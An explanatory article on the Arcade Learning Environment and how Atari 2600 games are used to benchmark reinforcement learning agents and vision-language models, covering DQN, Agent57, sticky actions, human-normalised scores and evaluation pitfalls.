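# The Arcade Learning Environment: Atari games as a test for reinforcement learning

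## How the platform turns Atari games into a test

The Arcade Learning Environment (ALE) is free, open-source software that connects a computer program to games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The program receives the screen image and the score and chooses the joystick movements. Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) introduced the software in *The Arcade Learning Environment* as a way to measure general competence, meaning whether one method can learn many different tasks without a specialist adapting it to each. A journal published the paper in 2013, and hundreds of other papers have since used the platform. The software is still maintained, and Farama's *ALE Release Notes* list a new version from May 2026.

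Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns from rewards instead of worked examples. At each step the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and gets back a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. In the ALE, the reward is the change in the game's score, and an episode is one playthrough, from reset to game over.

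An agent's result for an episode is the plain sum of its rewards. While learning, though, most agents try to maximize a discounted sum, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is slightly below 1 and later points count for less. Bellemare and colleagues set γ to 0.999 and let their learning agents act twelve times a second, so a point one minute away counts for about half as much as a point now. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) reports that agents generally score better when they learn this way, even though the final score is not discounted.

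### Why Atari games

A researcher who designs both the algorithm and the task can fit one to the other without meaning to. Bellemare and colleagues therefore wanted tasks that were varied enough to support a claim of generality, interesting enough to represent problems people face, and made by people with no stake in the experiment. Companies released over 500 games for the Atari 2600, including shooters, puzzles, sports and adventures, and designed them to challenge human players. The games are also practical for experiments because a cartridge typically holds 2 to 4 kilobytes of code and a modern computer can run the games far faster than the console did.

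Pong illustrates the advantage of testing on games that researchers didn't design themselves. Researchers' earlier versions of Pong had simple physics and matches of 200 to 1,000 steps. A match on the Atari can easily last 10,000 steps, and Bellemare and colleagues found that fully predicting the movement of the player's paddle requires knowing the last 18 actions, a complication an experimenter probably wouldn't have added on purpose.

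### One step of play

The joystick has nine positions, counting the centre and the diagonals, and the single button is either pressed or not. That makes 18 actions, one of which is to do nothing. The agent sends one action, and Stella, an open-source program that imitates the console, advances the game by one frame, which is 1/60 of a second of play. The ALE then returns the change in score and the new screen, an image 160 pixels wide and 210 high in up to 128 colours. This loop can run at up to 6,000 frames a second, 100 times as fast as a person plays.

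Stella only imitates the hardware, so the ALE adds code that identifies the score and detects the end of the game. Someone has to write the reward and ending rules for each game. Users still have to handle some quirks themselves. According to Farama's *Environments*, Breakout does not begin until the player presses the button, so without a press the screen stays frozen, no reward arrives and the episode never ends.

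The console has only 128 bytes (1,024 bits) of working memory, and the ALE can give the agent these bits instead of the picture. Machado and colleagues note that the memory and the joystick inputs are enough to work out what happens next. A single picture is not enough, because it does not show which way a ball is moving.

An episode normally ends when the game does, often with the loss of the last life. Researchers can also set a time limit, which a few games need. In Tennis, for example, an agent could make a game last forever by refusing to serve. The 2013 experiments stopped every episode after 18,000 frames, or five minutes.

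The ALE can also save the complete state of a game and restore it later, so a program can plan by using the emulator as a perfect model of the game. The program can save its position, try a sequence of actions, count the points, then go back and try another. Because the emulator is deterministic, the chosen sequence will then work exactly as it did in the trial.

### Frame skip, frame stacking and reward clipping

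Few agents choose a new action for each of the game's 60 frames a second. With frame skip, each chosen action repeats for a fixed number of frames. Bellemare and colleagues used five, and four later became usual. The main benefit is speed. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), which introduced the neural-network agent DQN, points out that emulating a frame takes much less computation than choosing an action. An agent that decides on every fourth frame can therefore play roughly four times as many games with a similar amount of computation.

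The choice of frame skip can hide objects from the agent. The lasers in Space Invaders blink, and with a skip of four, the agent saw only frames in which they were off. Mnih and colleagues had to use a skip of three for that one game. The skip is also easy to set wrongly. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) discloses that a built-in skip of four combined with another skip of four in its own code, so its agents acted only on every sixteenth frame, less than four times a second.

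Frame stacking gives the agent several recent images at once, so that it can estimate a ball's velocity as well as see its position. DQN received four images, each reduced to 84 by 84 pixels in greyscale.

Reward clipping limits every reward during training to the range from -1 to 1. Since scores come in whole points, any gain becomes 1 and any loss becomes -1. Score scales vary enormously between games, and clipping lets researchers use the same learning rate for all of them. Mnih and colleagues acknowledge that the agent then cannot distinguish large rewards from small ones, so a 10-point target and a 1,000-point target are worth the same to it. Researchers still evaluate the agent on the real score, both in 2013 and in *Optimistic Policy Regularization*.

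### The first experiments

Bellemare and colleagues tuned their methods on five games (Asterix, Beam Rider, Freeway, Seaquest and Space Invaders) and kept 50 others for the final test. They used separate games because a method that its designers have adjusted to particular games may do well only on those games. To avoid bias in choosing the 50, they narrowed Wikipedia's list of 381 Atari games to 123 by fixed criteria and drew from those at random.

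The learning algorithm was SARSA(λ), which was already standard. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in situation s. After each step it computes an error,

δ = r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where r is the reward just received and s′ and a′ are the next situation and action. A positive error means that the step went better than the estimate, so the algorithm raises the estimate. The parameter λ controls how much of the correction reaches earlier steps. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, and 5% of the time it acts at random in order to explore.

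Q was a weighted sum of features of the game, so a great deal depended on the features. The team compared five sets:

- Basic divides the screen into 16 by 14 tiles and records which of 128 colours appear in each, which gives 28,672 yes-or-no features.
- BASS uses only eight colours but adds pairs of features, so it can register a green object here together with a red one there.
- DISCO looks for moving objects, sorts them into classes and records their positions and velocities.
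- LSH turns the whole screen into a short code by a random procedure that tends to give similar screens similar codes.
- RAM ignores the screen and uses the 1,024 bits of memory, alone and in pairs.

Each trial consisted of 5,000 training episodes followed by 500 episodes without learning, and its result was the average score over those 500. The team ran 30 trials for every feature set on every game. For comparison, they also ran three agents that don't learn. One acted at random, one always repeated a single action, and one repeated a single action 95% of the time. For the last two, they reported the score of the best action in each game.

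Learning agents beat these baselines in 40 of the 55 games, but the baselines are a low bar. In Pong, the best learner beat every baseline with an average score of -19, which means it lost by about 21 points to 2. In three of the five tuning games, no learner beat all the baselines. In Freeway, for example, the best learner averaged 19.1, while mostly repeating one action earned 22.5.

BASS did best overall. Surprisingly, RAM did not beat the feature sets that used the picture. DISCO performed reasonably on the tuning games but badly on the others, scoring zero in Battle Zone, River Raid, Time Pilot and Tutankham, where even random play earned points. Nobody would have noticed this without separate test games, which is a strong reason for the split. Later researchers applied the split inconsistently. Machado and colleagues found that some work chose settings using the whole collection of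 games, and some tuned them separately for each game.

They also criticise the fixed number of training episodes. In many games a better player survives longer, so an agent that improves early gets more practice than other agents, which may exaggerate the final gap between them. Measuring training in frames, which later became common, avoids this.

The planning experiments used the save and restore functions. One second of play allows 18⁶⁰ sequences of actions, or about 10⁷⁵, which is far too many to try them all. Breadth-first search, which tries all the short sequences before any longer one, could search only about a third of a second ahead. UCT, the other method, mostly samples the branches that have scored best so far but still samples the rest, and it searched up to 300 frames ahead, or five seconds.

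At least one of the two search methods beat all the learners and baselines in 49 of the 55 games, sometimes by very large margins. In Asterix, UCT averaged 290,700 points, while the best learner averaged 987. But the search methods had a perfect model of the game and were free to take around 15 seconds to choose each action, or some 15 hours for a full five-minute game. Their scores show how many points were available to a player with foresight, and are not evidence that anything had learned to play.

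Both search and learning did poorly on Montezuma's Revenge, a platform game with very few rewards. The two search methods scored 0, and the best learner averaged 10.7. UCT struggled because when no sequence of actions earns a point within five seconds, it rates them all equally. It had similar trouble in Freeway, where it averaged 0.4, far below the agent that mostly repeated one action.

### Comparing an agent with a person

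A thousand points may be a triumph in one game and nothing in another, so averaging raw scores over 55 games is meaningless. Bellemare and colleagues proposed rescaling each score to a range set by reference scores, such as those of their baselines. They considered human references and had doubts: people often play without trying to maximise the score, and they bring knowledge that the agent lacks. The field adopted a human reference anyway. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, give the formula for what is now the human-normalised score, computed for each game:

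human-normalised score = (agent score − random score) / (human score − random score)

The formula gives random play a score of 0 and the human a score of 1. The 2013 results include scores on a few games, averaged over five episodes, from one beginner who had never played an Atari 2600. The team did not offer these as an accurate human benchmark, but they are enough to try the formula on.

In H.E.R.O., the BASS agent scored 6,459, random play 712 and the human beginner 6,087. Subtracting the random score from the other two gives a ratio of 5,747 / 5,375, or 1.07, so the agent did slightly better than the human. In Seaquest, the scores were 665, 108 and 156, which gives 557 / 48, or 11.6. This ratio is so high because the beginner barely beat random play, leaving a denominator of only 48, rather than because BASS played remarkably well.

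The formula fails in Boxing, where BASS scored 16, random play -1 and the beginner -2. The denominator is therefore -1 and the result is -17, and a stronger agent would get an even lower number. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) uses the absolute value of the denominator, which turns -17 into 17. This restores the order of the agents, but it gives the beginner -1 instead of the 1 a human is supposed to get.

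Van Hasselt and colleagues list much higher human reference scores, which they take from DeepMind's 2015 paper on DQN. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists even higher ones and describes them as a professional's. It credits the same 2015 paper, but its Seaquest score is 42,055 points, while van Hasselt and colleagues list 20,182. Here are the same three BASS scores against each reference, using the random scores that go with it.

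| Game | BASS score | Against the 2013 beginner | Against the 2015 list | Against the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.E.R.O. | 6,459 | 1.07 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Seaquest | 665 | 11.6 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Boxing | 16 | -17 | 3.8 | 1.3 |

By one human reference, an agent plays Seaquest eleven times as well as a human, while by another the same agent reaches only 3% of human level. The comparison is rough because playing conditions differed between the papers, but it shows that whether an agent counts as "human-level" depends on which human the researchers chose. Even the higher references are not the upper limit of human play. *GDI* (2021) argues that the usual human baseline is far below the best players, that claims of superhuman performance based on it are misleading, and that human world records make a better comparison.

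## Evidence from scores: DQN, Agent57 and later agents

The best of the first learning agents lost badly at Pong. By the end of 2013 a new agent, DQN, was winning by about 21 to 1, and in 2020 Agent57 beat the human reference score on all 57 games in what had become the standard set. Most claims about Atari-playing agents are based on results like these, but the strength of this evidence depends on how long the agents practised and which human's scores they were compared with.

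### How DQN learns

In the deep Q-network (DQN), Mnih and colleagues replaced the hand-designed features of earlier agents with a convolutional neural network, which learns its own features in the form of small filters. The network applies each filter across the whole picture, so a filter that responds to a ball does so wherever the ball appears. It takes the stack of four recent images as input and outputs an estimate Q(s, a) for each available action. The agent begins by acting entirely at random. Over the first million frames the share of random actions falls to 10%, and from then on the agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate, as SARSA(λ) does.

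The agent learns as it plays, by repeating four steps:

1. It acts, then stores the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation in a replay memory, which holds the most recent million experiences.
2. It draws 32 stored experiences at random.
3. For each one it computes a target, which is the reward plus γ times the highest estimate in the next situation. If the game ended there, the target is just the reward.
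4. It adjusts the network's weights slightly, so that each estimate moves towards its target.

Suppose the reward is 1, γ is 0.99, the best value in the next situation is 10 and the current estimate is 8. Then

target = 1 + 0.99 × 10 = 10.9
error = 10.9 − 8 = 2.9

The estimate was too low, so the adjustment raises it, but only part of the way to 10.9. The same weights produce the estimates for every other situation, and a large change could make those worse.

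SARSA(λ) builds its target from the action the agent took next, while DQN uses the action it estimates to be best. DQN needs this because much of its replay memory comes from an older, worse policy, so the recorded next action may be one the agent would no longer choose.

Replay also keeps the training data varied. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, and an agent whose current policy favors moving left will collect experience almost entirely from the left of the screen. Sampling stored experiences at random mixes in older play from other parts of the screen. It also lets the agent learn from each experience many times. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) report in *From Pixels to Actions* that DQN did far worse without replay.

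In the 2013 version, the network being corrected also supplied the target, so raising one estimate could raise the estimate for the similar situation that follows, which raised the target again. To address this problem, DeepMind added a second network in 2015, a copy of the first, to supply the next-situation values. The copy stays fixed for a set number of steps and then takes on the first network's current weights. In the example above, the 10 would come from the copy and the 8 from the network in training.

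### From seven games to 49

Mnih and colleagues first tried DQN on seven games. They trained a new network for each game but kept the design and settings the same, apart from the frame skip in Space Invaders. Their human reference was an expert player's median score after about two hours of playing each game. The last column shows the human-normalised scores calculated from their figures.

| Game | Random | DQN | Human | Human-normalised score |
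|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 168 | 31 | 5.6 |
| Pong | -20.4 | 20 | -3 | 2.3 |
| Enduro | 0 | 470 | 368 | 1.3 |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 4,092 | 7,456 | 0.53 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 581 | 3,690 | 0.11 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 1,952 | 18,900 | 0.10 |
| Seaquest | 110 | 1,705 | 28,010 | 0.06 |

DQN's average score was higher than those of the earlier learning agents on all seven games, and higher than the human's on three. Mnih and colleagues also call its Beam Rider score close to human performance, which overstates a score of 0.53. They suggest that the three games where DQN scored lowest are harder because they require a long-term strategy.

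The 2015 *Nature* paper *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* extended the test to 49 games, again using the same settings for every game. The human reference was now a professional games tester. According to Kumaran and Hassabis, DQN beat earlier machine learning methods on 43 games. It reached more than 75% of the tester's level on 29 games and fell short of that on the other 20, including Montezuma's Revenge, where it scored 0. "Human-level" in the title therefore has a fairly loose meaning.

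Researchers then worked on DQN's weaknesses one at a time. One was that taking the highest of several noisy estimates tends to pick one that is too high. If five actions are all worth 10 and the estimates run from 8 to 12, the target uses 12. Van Hasselt and colleagues reduced this bias by choosing the action with one network and taking its value from the other. *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) combined this change with five other improvements in a single agent. These five include prioritised replay, which draws experiences with large errors more often, and multi-step learning, which adds up several actual rewards before relying on an estimate.

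### Why rare rewards defeated these agents

The update rule explains the score of zero in Montezuma's Revenge. Suppose an agent has never scored and all its estimates are 0. The reward and the best next value are both 0, so the target and the error are also 0, and the estimates don't change until the agent happens to get a reward.

Random actions are unlikely to find a reward that takes a long sequence of decisions to reach. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) estimates that reaching the first key in Montezuma's Revenge takes about 70 decisions. In Private Eye, a detective game, getting the gun takes around 600 decisions in the right order.

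Skiing is hard for another reason. The player must pass through every gate on the way down, and each missed gate adds five seconds to the final time. But the reward arrives only at the end, so the agent has to work out which of its many earlier actions added time. Discounting makes this harder. If an agent decides 15 times a second with a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward one minute away is worth about a ten-thousandth of its full value. With γ at 0.9999, the reward keeps 91% of its value. Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) found in *Agent57* that an existing agent could beat the human reference in Skiing with the higher γ, but that using it on every game made learning very unstable.

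### How Agent57 explores

Agent57 builds on an earlier DeepMind agent called Never Give Up, which adds a bonus to the reward whenever it reaches an unfamiliar situation. The bonus combines two measures of novelty:

bonus = e × min(max(α, 1), 5)

Here e measures novelty within the current episode. The agent compares each observation with a memory of what it has seen so far in the episode, and e shrinks quickly as the agent revisits the same places. α measures novelty over the whole of training and shrinks much more slowly. If e is 0.2 and α is 3, the bonus is 0.6. Once a place has become thoroughly familiar, α falls below 1, but the formula then uses 1 instead, so the same e gives a bonus of 0.2. The agent is therefore still rewarded for moving around in each new episode, even through rooms it has visited thousands of times.

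Too much curiosity costs points, and the right amount varies by game. Agent57 therefore learns 32 policies, each with its own weight β on the bonus and its own discount γ:

total reward = game reward + β × bonus

Policies with a large β explore and give little weight to distant rewards. Those with a β near 0 try to score points and use discount factors as high as 0.9999.

A controller chooses one policy at the start of each episode. It mostly picks the policies that have earned the most points in recent episodes, but still tries the others. It ignores older episodes because the best choice can change. In Skiing the controller soon settled on a high discount factor, while in Crazy Climber it favoured exploration early on and later shifted towards playing for points.

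Agent57 also estimates game rewards and bonuses with two separate networks. Badia and colleagues show why this helps in an empty room with one coin, where touching the coin earns a point and ends the episode. An agent scores best by walking straight to the coin, but it collects the most bonuses by avoiding the coin and visiting every other square. Never Give Up tried to learn both behaviors with one network, and as the bonus grew, its point-seeking policy no longer found the coin reliably. Using two networks largely solved the problem. The Atari game Surround has a similar conflict, because trapping the opponent wins a point but sends the player back to the start. Never Give Up played Surround about as well as a random agent, while the version with separate networks played almost perfectly.

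### All 57 games, after 78 billion frames

Agent57 was the first reinforcement learning agent to beat the human reference on all 57 games. It did so on 51 of them within 5 billion frames. Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall! and Private Eye were among those that took longer, and Skiing came last, after 78 billion frames, or about 41 years of continuous play at normal speed.

Skiing has an unusually strong human reference, which partly explains the delay. The human scored -4,337, compared with -17,098 for random play and -3,272 for a perfect run. The high discount factor also makes the total reward vary a lot between attempts, so the agent needs more attempts to learn. Agent57's published scores slightly overstate its performance, since each is the highest average the agent reached at any point in training.

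The 57-game result also shows that an average can mislead. MuZero, a DeepMind agent that plans with a learned model of the game, had a higher mean human-normalised score than Agent57 (57 against 48) but beat the human on only 51 games. It scored 275 times the human level in Beam Rider and no better than random play in Venture. Badia and colleagues also cap each game's score at 1, the human level, before averaging, to stop a few huge scores from hiding failures.

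### Learning from less play

After Agent57, the obvious next goal was to reduce the amount of practice an agent needed. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) introduced MEME, an agent that reached human level in about 390 million frames, roughly a two-hundredth of the experience Agent57 needed. In Alien, MEME averaged 83,683 points after a billion frames, compared with 3,094 for Agent57. Agent57 eventually reached 252,890, but it took 90 billion frames. In Asterix, however, MEME scored more after 200 million frames than Agent57 did after 90 billion.

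The Atari 100k test is much stricter, allowing an agent only 100,000 decisions in each of 26 games (400,000 frames, or just under two hours of play). Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues proposed it along with SimPLe, an agent that learns to predict what the game will show next and trains partly on those predictions. They reported that SimPLe beat Rainbow. Castro (2025) recounts in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* that other researchers then tuned Rainbow properly for the short test and found it much stronger. The original comparison had mostly measured how well each agent's settings suited two hours of play.

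In 2023 Max Schwarzer and colleagues raised the average score on Atari 100k above human level with BBF, a descendant of DQN with a much larger network. They also trained BBF for longer than the test allows, to check that it kept improving and was not just tuned for short training runs.

Researchers compare their agents with different sets of other agents, so it is hard to say which now leads the short test. *From Observations to Events* (2026) compares new agents with DreamerV3, HarmonyDream and Simulus, all of which learn a model of the game. *NASDAQ* (2026) compares the NASDAQ agent with DreamerV3, an improved Rainbow and two others, but not with BBF. Results from four of the games in *NASDAQ* serve as examples, alongside the human reference from *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*.

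| Game | Improved Rainbow | DreamerV3 | NASDAQ | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 728 | 1,118 | 1,183 | 7,128 |
| Battle Zone | 12,422 | 20,300 | 4,880 | 37,188 |
| Boxing | 28 | 82 | 75 | 12 |
| Freeway | 6 | 0 | 13 | 30 |

All three agents easily beat the human in Boxing but score well below the human in the other games. An agent can therefore average above human level on this test while playing many individual games badly.

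The hardest games are still difficult for agents trained for 200 million frames (about 38 days of play), the length that DQN made standard. Lintunen and Machado tested their agent, Wayfarer, on ten games that Badia and colleagues had picked out because progress on them had been slow. Wayfarer learns skills that last for many steps, such as crossing a room or going down a ladder, and can choose a whole skill as if it were a single action. It finds these skills without using the score, by looking for features of the game that change slowly during play. For each feature, it learns one skill that increases it and one that decreases it. In Private Eye, a single skill led all the way to the gun after 6% of training.

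Wayfarer's median human-normalised score on the ten games was 0.69 and its mean was 0.54. That put it ahead of Rainbow and level with DreamerV3, which collects experience from several copies of the game at once. Lintunen and Machado claim the best result among agents that learn from one running game, not a record across all 57 games. In Pitfall!, none of the agents they compared scored above zero. Castro notes that many researchers now regard the ALE as saturated, with little left to gain. That view is reasonable if agents can practise without limit, but these results make it hard to defend when they are limited to 200 million frames.

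### AtariBench: general-purpose models play

All the agents so far learned by playing. *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tested vision-language models, general-purpose AI models that take in images and text. For each of 20 games, the models received written instructions, recent frames and a few earlier moments when they had scored or lost a life. They replied with brief reasoning and up to ten actions. The game paused while they worked, so slow replies carried no penalty.

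Each run lasted 30 seconds of game time, and if a game ended early, a new one started immediately. The fixed length matters because Fu and colleagues found that adding one line to the prompt, telling a model to avoid being hit, could change both its survival time and its score.

They tested three of Google's Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3 Flash and 2.5 Flash), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and its smaller Mini version, Anthropic's Claude models Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and also DeepSeek V3.1 and GLM 5.1. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 had the best average ranks, and random play was near the bottom. The scores themselves were low. These are averages over ten runs for four of the models, with little or no extra reasoning:

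| Model | Air Raid | Breakout | Fishing Derby | Pacman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 225 | 4.5 | -8.4 | 31.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 300 | 3.7 | -7.2 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 255 | 2.3 | -9.0 | 18.0 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 217.5 | 3.9 | -8.0 | 13.9 |

A negative score in Fishing Derby means the opponent was winning. The Air Raid scores varied so much between runs that the order in that column means little. These scores can't be compared with DQN's, because 30 seconds leaves much less time to score.

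For a fairer comparison, Fu and colleagues gave reinforcement learning agents the same 30 seconds as the vision-language models. Trained agents were publicly available for 16 of the games, and these agents ranked first on 14. However, each agent had trained on the game it was playing, while the vision-language models had only instructions and a few examples from their own play.

On multiple-choice questions about short sequences of frames, the models identified objects and their positions with 61% to 100% accuracy, but judged motion with only 47% to 74% accuracy. In one Breakout run, Gemini 3.1 Pro described the ball as moving down and to the right when it was moving down and to the left, then moved the paddle right five times. More reasoning did not reliably help. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy on the motion questions fell from 69% to 60% with a higher reasoning setting.

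### One method, many separate players

AtariBench tests whether one trained model can play many games. Researchers trained DQN and Agent57 separately on each game, so those agents' scores don't measure this ability. DQN's 2015 results on 49 games came from 49 different networks, and they don't show whether the network that had learned Pong could play Breakout. They do show that one learning method, with the same settings throughout, can produce strong players of many different games, which is the kind of generality Bellemare and colleagues wanted to measure.

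Scores are less reliable for deciding which of two methods is better. Castro shows that the ranking of DQN and Rainbow can change with the choice of games. Castro also cites work in which changing only the optimiser, the routine that adjusts the network's weights, significantly improved DQN.

Scores also reveal little about why an agent succeeds. Researchers can test whether one part of an agent matters by removing it and training the agent again. At 100 million frames, for example, Wayfarer's median score was 2.5 times as high with its learned skills as without them. But this test does not show what the trained network responds to on the screen. An agent that follows the ball in Breakout and one that relies on another cue could earn the same score, and the difference might appear only when someone changes the game.

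## Evidence from changing the rules of the test

An agent can score well in an Atari game without looking at the screen. The console had no source of randomness and the ALE starts each game in the same state every time, so in almost every game the same actions always lead to the same result. An agent can therefore replay a memorised sequence of actions, which is called open-loop play. A small change to the rules can reveal this when the score alone doesn't.

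### The Brute

To find out how well memorising can work, Machado and colleagues tested the Brute, an algorithm built to exploit determinism. It stores the games it has played as a tree, in which each branch is a sequence of actions and the screens that followed them. After each episode, it works backwards along the branch it just played and values each action at its immediate reward plus the value of the best known continuation. It needs to try an action only once after a given sequence, because the result will always be the same. In the next episode, it follows the best branch found so far, occasionally taking a random action that may lead to a better one.

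The Brute never learns to take similar actions on similar screens. If a ball arrives one pixel lower than before, the game is on a new branch, and the tree has no information about what to do there.

The Brute still did surprisingly well. Machado and colleagues cite a 2015 comparison in which it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. In their own test, which gave each agent 50 million frames on the five tuning games, the Brute beat DQN in Asterix and Space Invaders and lost in the other three.

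### Sticky actions

The remedy was sticky actions, in which the game executes the agent's new action with probability 0.75 at every frame and repeats the previously executed action with probability 0.25.

Suppose an agent has been moving left and now chooses right. For the old action to continue for exactly k more frames, the game must repeat it k times and then accept the new one:

P(k) = 0.25ᵏ × 0.75

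The new action therefore starts at once 75% of the time, one frame late 19% of the time and two frames late 5% of the time. After it has started, it is itself the previous action, so further repeats make no difference. With the usual frame skip of four, the agent's choice is lost completely only if all four frames repeat the old action, which has a probability of 0.25⁴, or about 0.4%. (The 2017 preprint swaps the two factors and prints 0.75ᵏ × 0.25, which would mean that only a quarter of new actions start on time. The team later corrected it.)

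According to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, 0.25 was the highest setting at which human testers could not detect any lag. But if a memorised sequence changes action 20 times, the chance that every change happens on time is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%.

Machado and colleagues repeated their experiment with sticky actions. The third agent in the table combines SARSA(λ) with Blob-PROST, a set of hand-designed screen features.

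| Game | Brute | Brute, sticky | Blob-PROST | Blob-PROST, sticky | DQN | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 4,173 | 3,411 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 2,098 | 1,851 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.1 | 31.8 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,340 | 1,204 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 723 | 583 | 673 | 687 |

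Sticky actions cut the Brute's score in Asterix by 96% and DQN's by 11%. They also cut the Blob-PROST agent's score by 10% to 19% in four of the games, so they can lower scores even for an agent that chooses its actions based on the screen.

DQN's results show that it can learn to play without relying on determinism. They don't rule out memorisation by a DQN trained in the deterministic games, because the team trained new agents for the sticky version instead of testing the old ones in it. They also don't show which parts of the picture DQN uses, since an agent that follows a misleading cue would still cope well with sticky actions.

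An earlier experiment by Matthew Hausknecht and Peter Stone suggests that training conditions matter. They evolved neural networks to play Atari games. Networks that had memorised their games did much worse when a little randomness was added. Networks evolved with some randomness scored lower in the deterministic games but held up better when conditions varied.

### Other ways to add randomness

Researchers had already tried several other ways to discourage memorising, and Machado and colleagues compared them with sticky actions.

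The 2015 version of DQN began each game by doing nothing for a random number of steps, up to 30. This doesn't interfere with the agent's choices, but everything after the start is still deterministic. There are at most 31 different openings, so a memorising agent could in principle learn a separate sequence of actions for each. In Freeway, idling at the start has no effect.

Other researchers started the agent from random points in a game that a person had played. This tests the agent in more varied situations, but again the rest of the game is deterministic. It also makes scores hard to compare, because a player can win 21 points in a full game of Pong but not when starting near the end of one.

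A third method occasionally replaces the agent's action with a random one. This keeps the game unpredictable throughout but can punish good play. In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, and hopping off the edge costs a life. A random action can cause that hop however careful the agent is. With sticky actions, the agent can protect itself by releasing the joystick before it lands on an edge cube, because the old action will probably have stopped by the time it could push the character off.

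### Scoring during training

Many researchers reported the score of the best policy their agent had found at any point in training. That score is partly luck, because it is the highest of many noisy measurements, and it doesn't show how the agent performed afterwards. In Centipede, the Blob-PROST agent reached a high score early in training and then could no longer repeat it. DQN's best score was much lower, but its play was steadier.

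Machado and colleagues proposed reporting the average score over the last 100 training episodes at 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames. These averages reflect how well an agent plays while it is still learning, and a late collapse in performance lowers its reported score.

They reran DQN and the Blob-PROST agent on 60 games with this scoring and sticky actions. Each was better in an equal number of games. DQN's learned features were therefore no better overall than hand-designed ones. DQN was also slow to learn them, and after 10 million frames it was ahead in fewer than a fifth of the games. The overall tie hides big differences between games:

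| Game, after 200 million frames | Blob-PROST | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 4,395 | 2,867 |
| Beam Rider | 2,232 | 5,701 |
| Freeway | 31.8 | 33.0 |
| Seaquest | 1,403 | 1,486 |
| Space Invaders | 760 | 824 |

DQN's average score in Asterix had been higher, at 3,423, after half as much training. Its five runs differed so much that the drop may be due to chance. That variation is also a reason for caution about the original DQN results, which came from a single run.

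### Game modes, continuous actions and today's defaults

Many Atari games came with switches for choosing a mode or difficulty. Machado and colleagues made these available in the ALE so that researchers could test whether learning one version of a game helps with another. Farama lists 16 versions of Freeway (eight modes, each with two difficulty levels) and 32 of Space Invaders. Montezuma's Revenge has only one.

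Jesse Farebrother and Pablo Samuel Castro added continuous actions in 2024. Instead of picking one of 18 actions, the agent gives three numbers: how far to push the joystick, in which direction, and how hard to press the button. The ALE converts these into the ordinary actions by comparing them with a threshold. Researchers can compare agents designed for continuous control with agents that choose from the 18 actions on the same games. Until Farama fixed an error in May 2026, the ALE converted a push down and to the left into the wrong action, so some results from earlier versions may be unreliable.

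The sources disagree about continuous actions in games such as Pong and Breakout, which people originally played with a paddle, a knob that turns smoothly. According to Farama's notes on the 2024 release, only these games benefit from continuous actions, but Castro writes that the new feature does not yet support paddles.

The current release is version 0.12.1, which came out on 16 August 2026 according to *ale-py 0.12.1* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2026). Sticky actions have been available since 2015, but whether they are on by default depends on how a researcher starts the game:

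| Way of starting a game | Default chance of repeating the old action | Default frame skip |
|---|---|---|
| Standard version, "v5" | 0.25 | 4 |
| Older version, "NoFrameskip-v4" | 0 | 1 (no skipping) |
| Interface for running many games in parallel | 0 | 4 |

The parallel settings come from the Farama Foundation's *ALE Vector Environment Guide*. Farama describes the older version as the most popular. A paper that mentions only "default settings" may therefore describe either a deterministic test or a random one.

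### Time limits and world records

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, noted that the 2017 recommendations had left the time limit for each game open. Machado's team stopped each game after five minutes, while most other recent work allowed 30. In Atlantis and Enduro, a good agent never dies, so playing six times as long gives roughly six times the score. When several agents survive until the limit, as happened in Atlantis and Video Pinball, small differences between their scores mean very little.

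Toromanoff and colleagues therefore removed the limit and stopped a game only after five minutes without reward. They needed this rule because a bug sometimes froze Battle Zone. In one test, 20 hours of random actions neither scored a point nor ended the game. They also found that passing one million points in Asterix produced a reward of minus one million, so an agent good enough to pass that mark could end up with a lower score than a weaker one.

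They also replaced the usual human reference with world records, which were available for 58 games. On the human-normalised scale, the record in the median game was about 44 times the usual human reference. Rainbow's published median on that scale was 2, or twice human level, but its performance was much lower when measured against the records. In this table, 100% means matching the record and 0% means random play.

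| Rainbow's results | Time limit | Median | Games above the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| As originally published | 30 minutes | 4.20% | 2 |
| Retrained under the 2017 rules | 5 minutes | 2.35% | 0 |
| Retrained under the 2017 rules | 30 minutes | 2.61% | 1 |
| Retrained under the 2017 rules | None | 2.83% | 3 |

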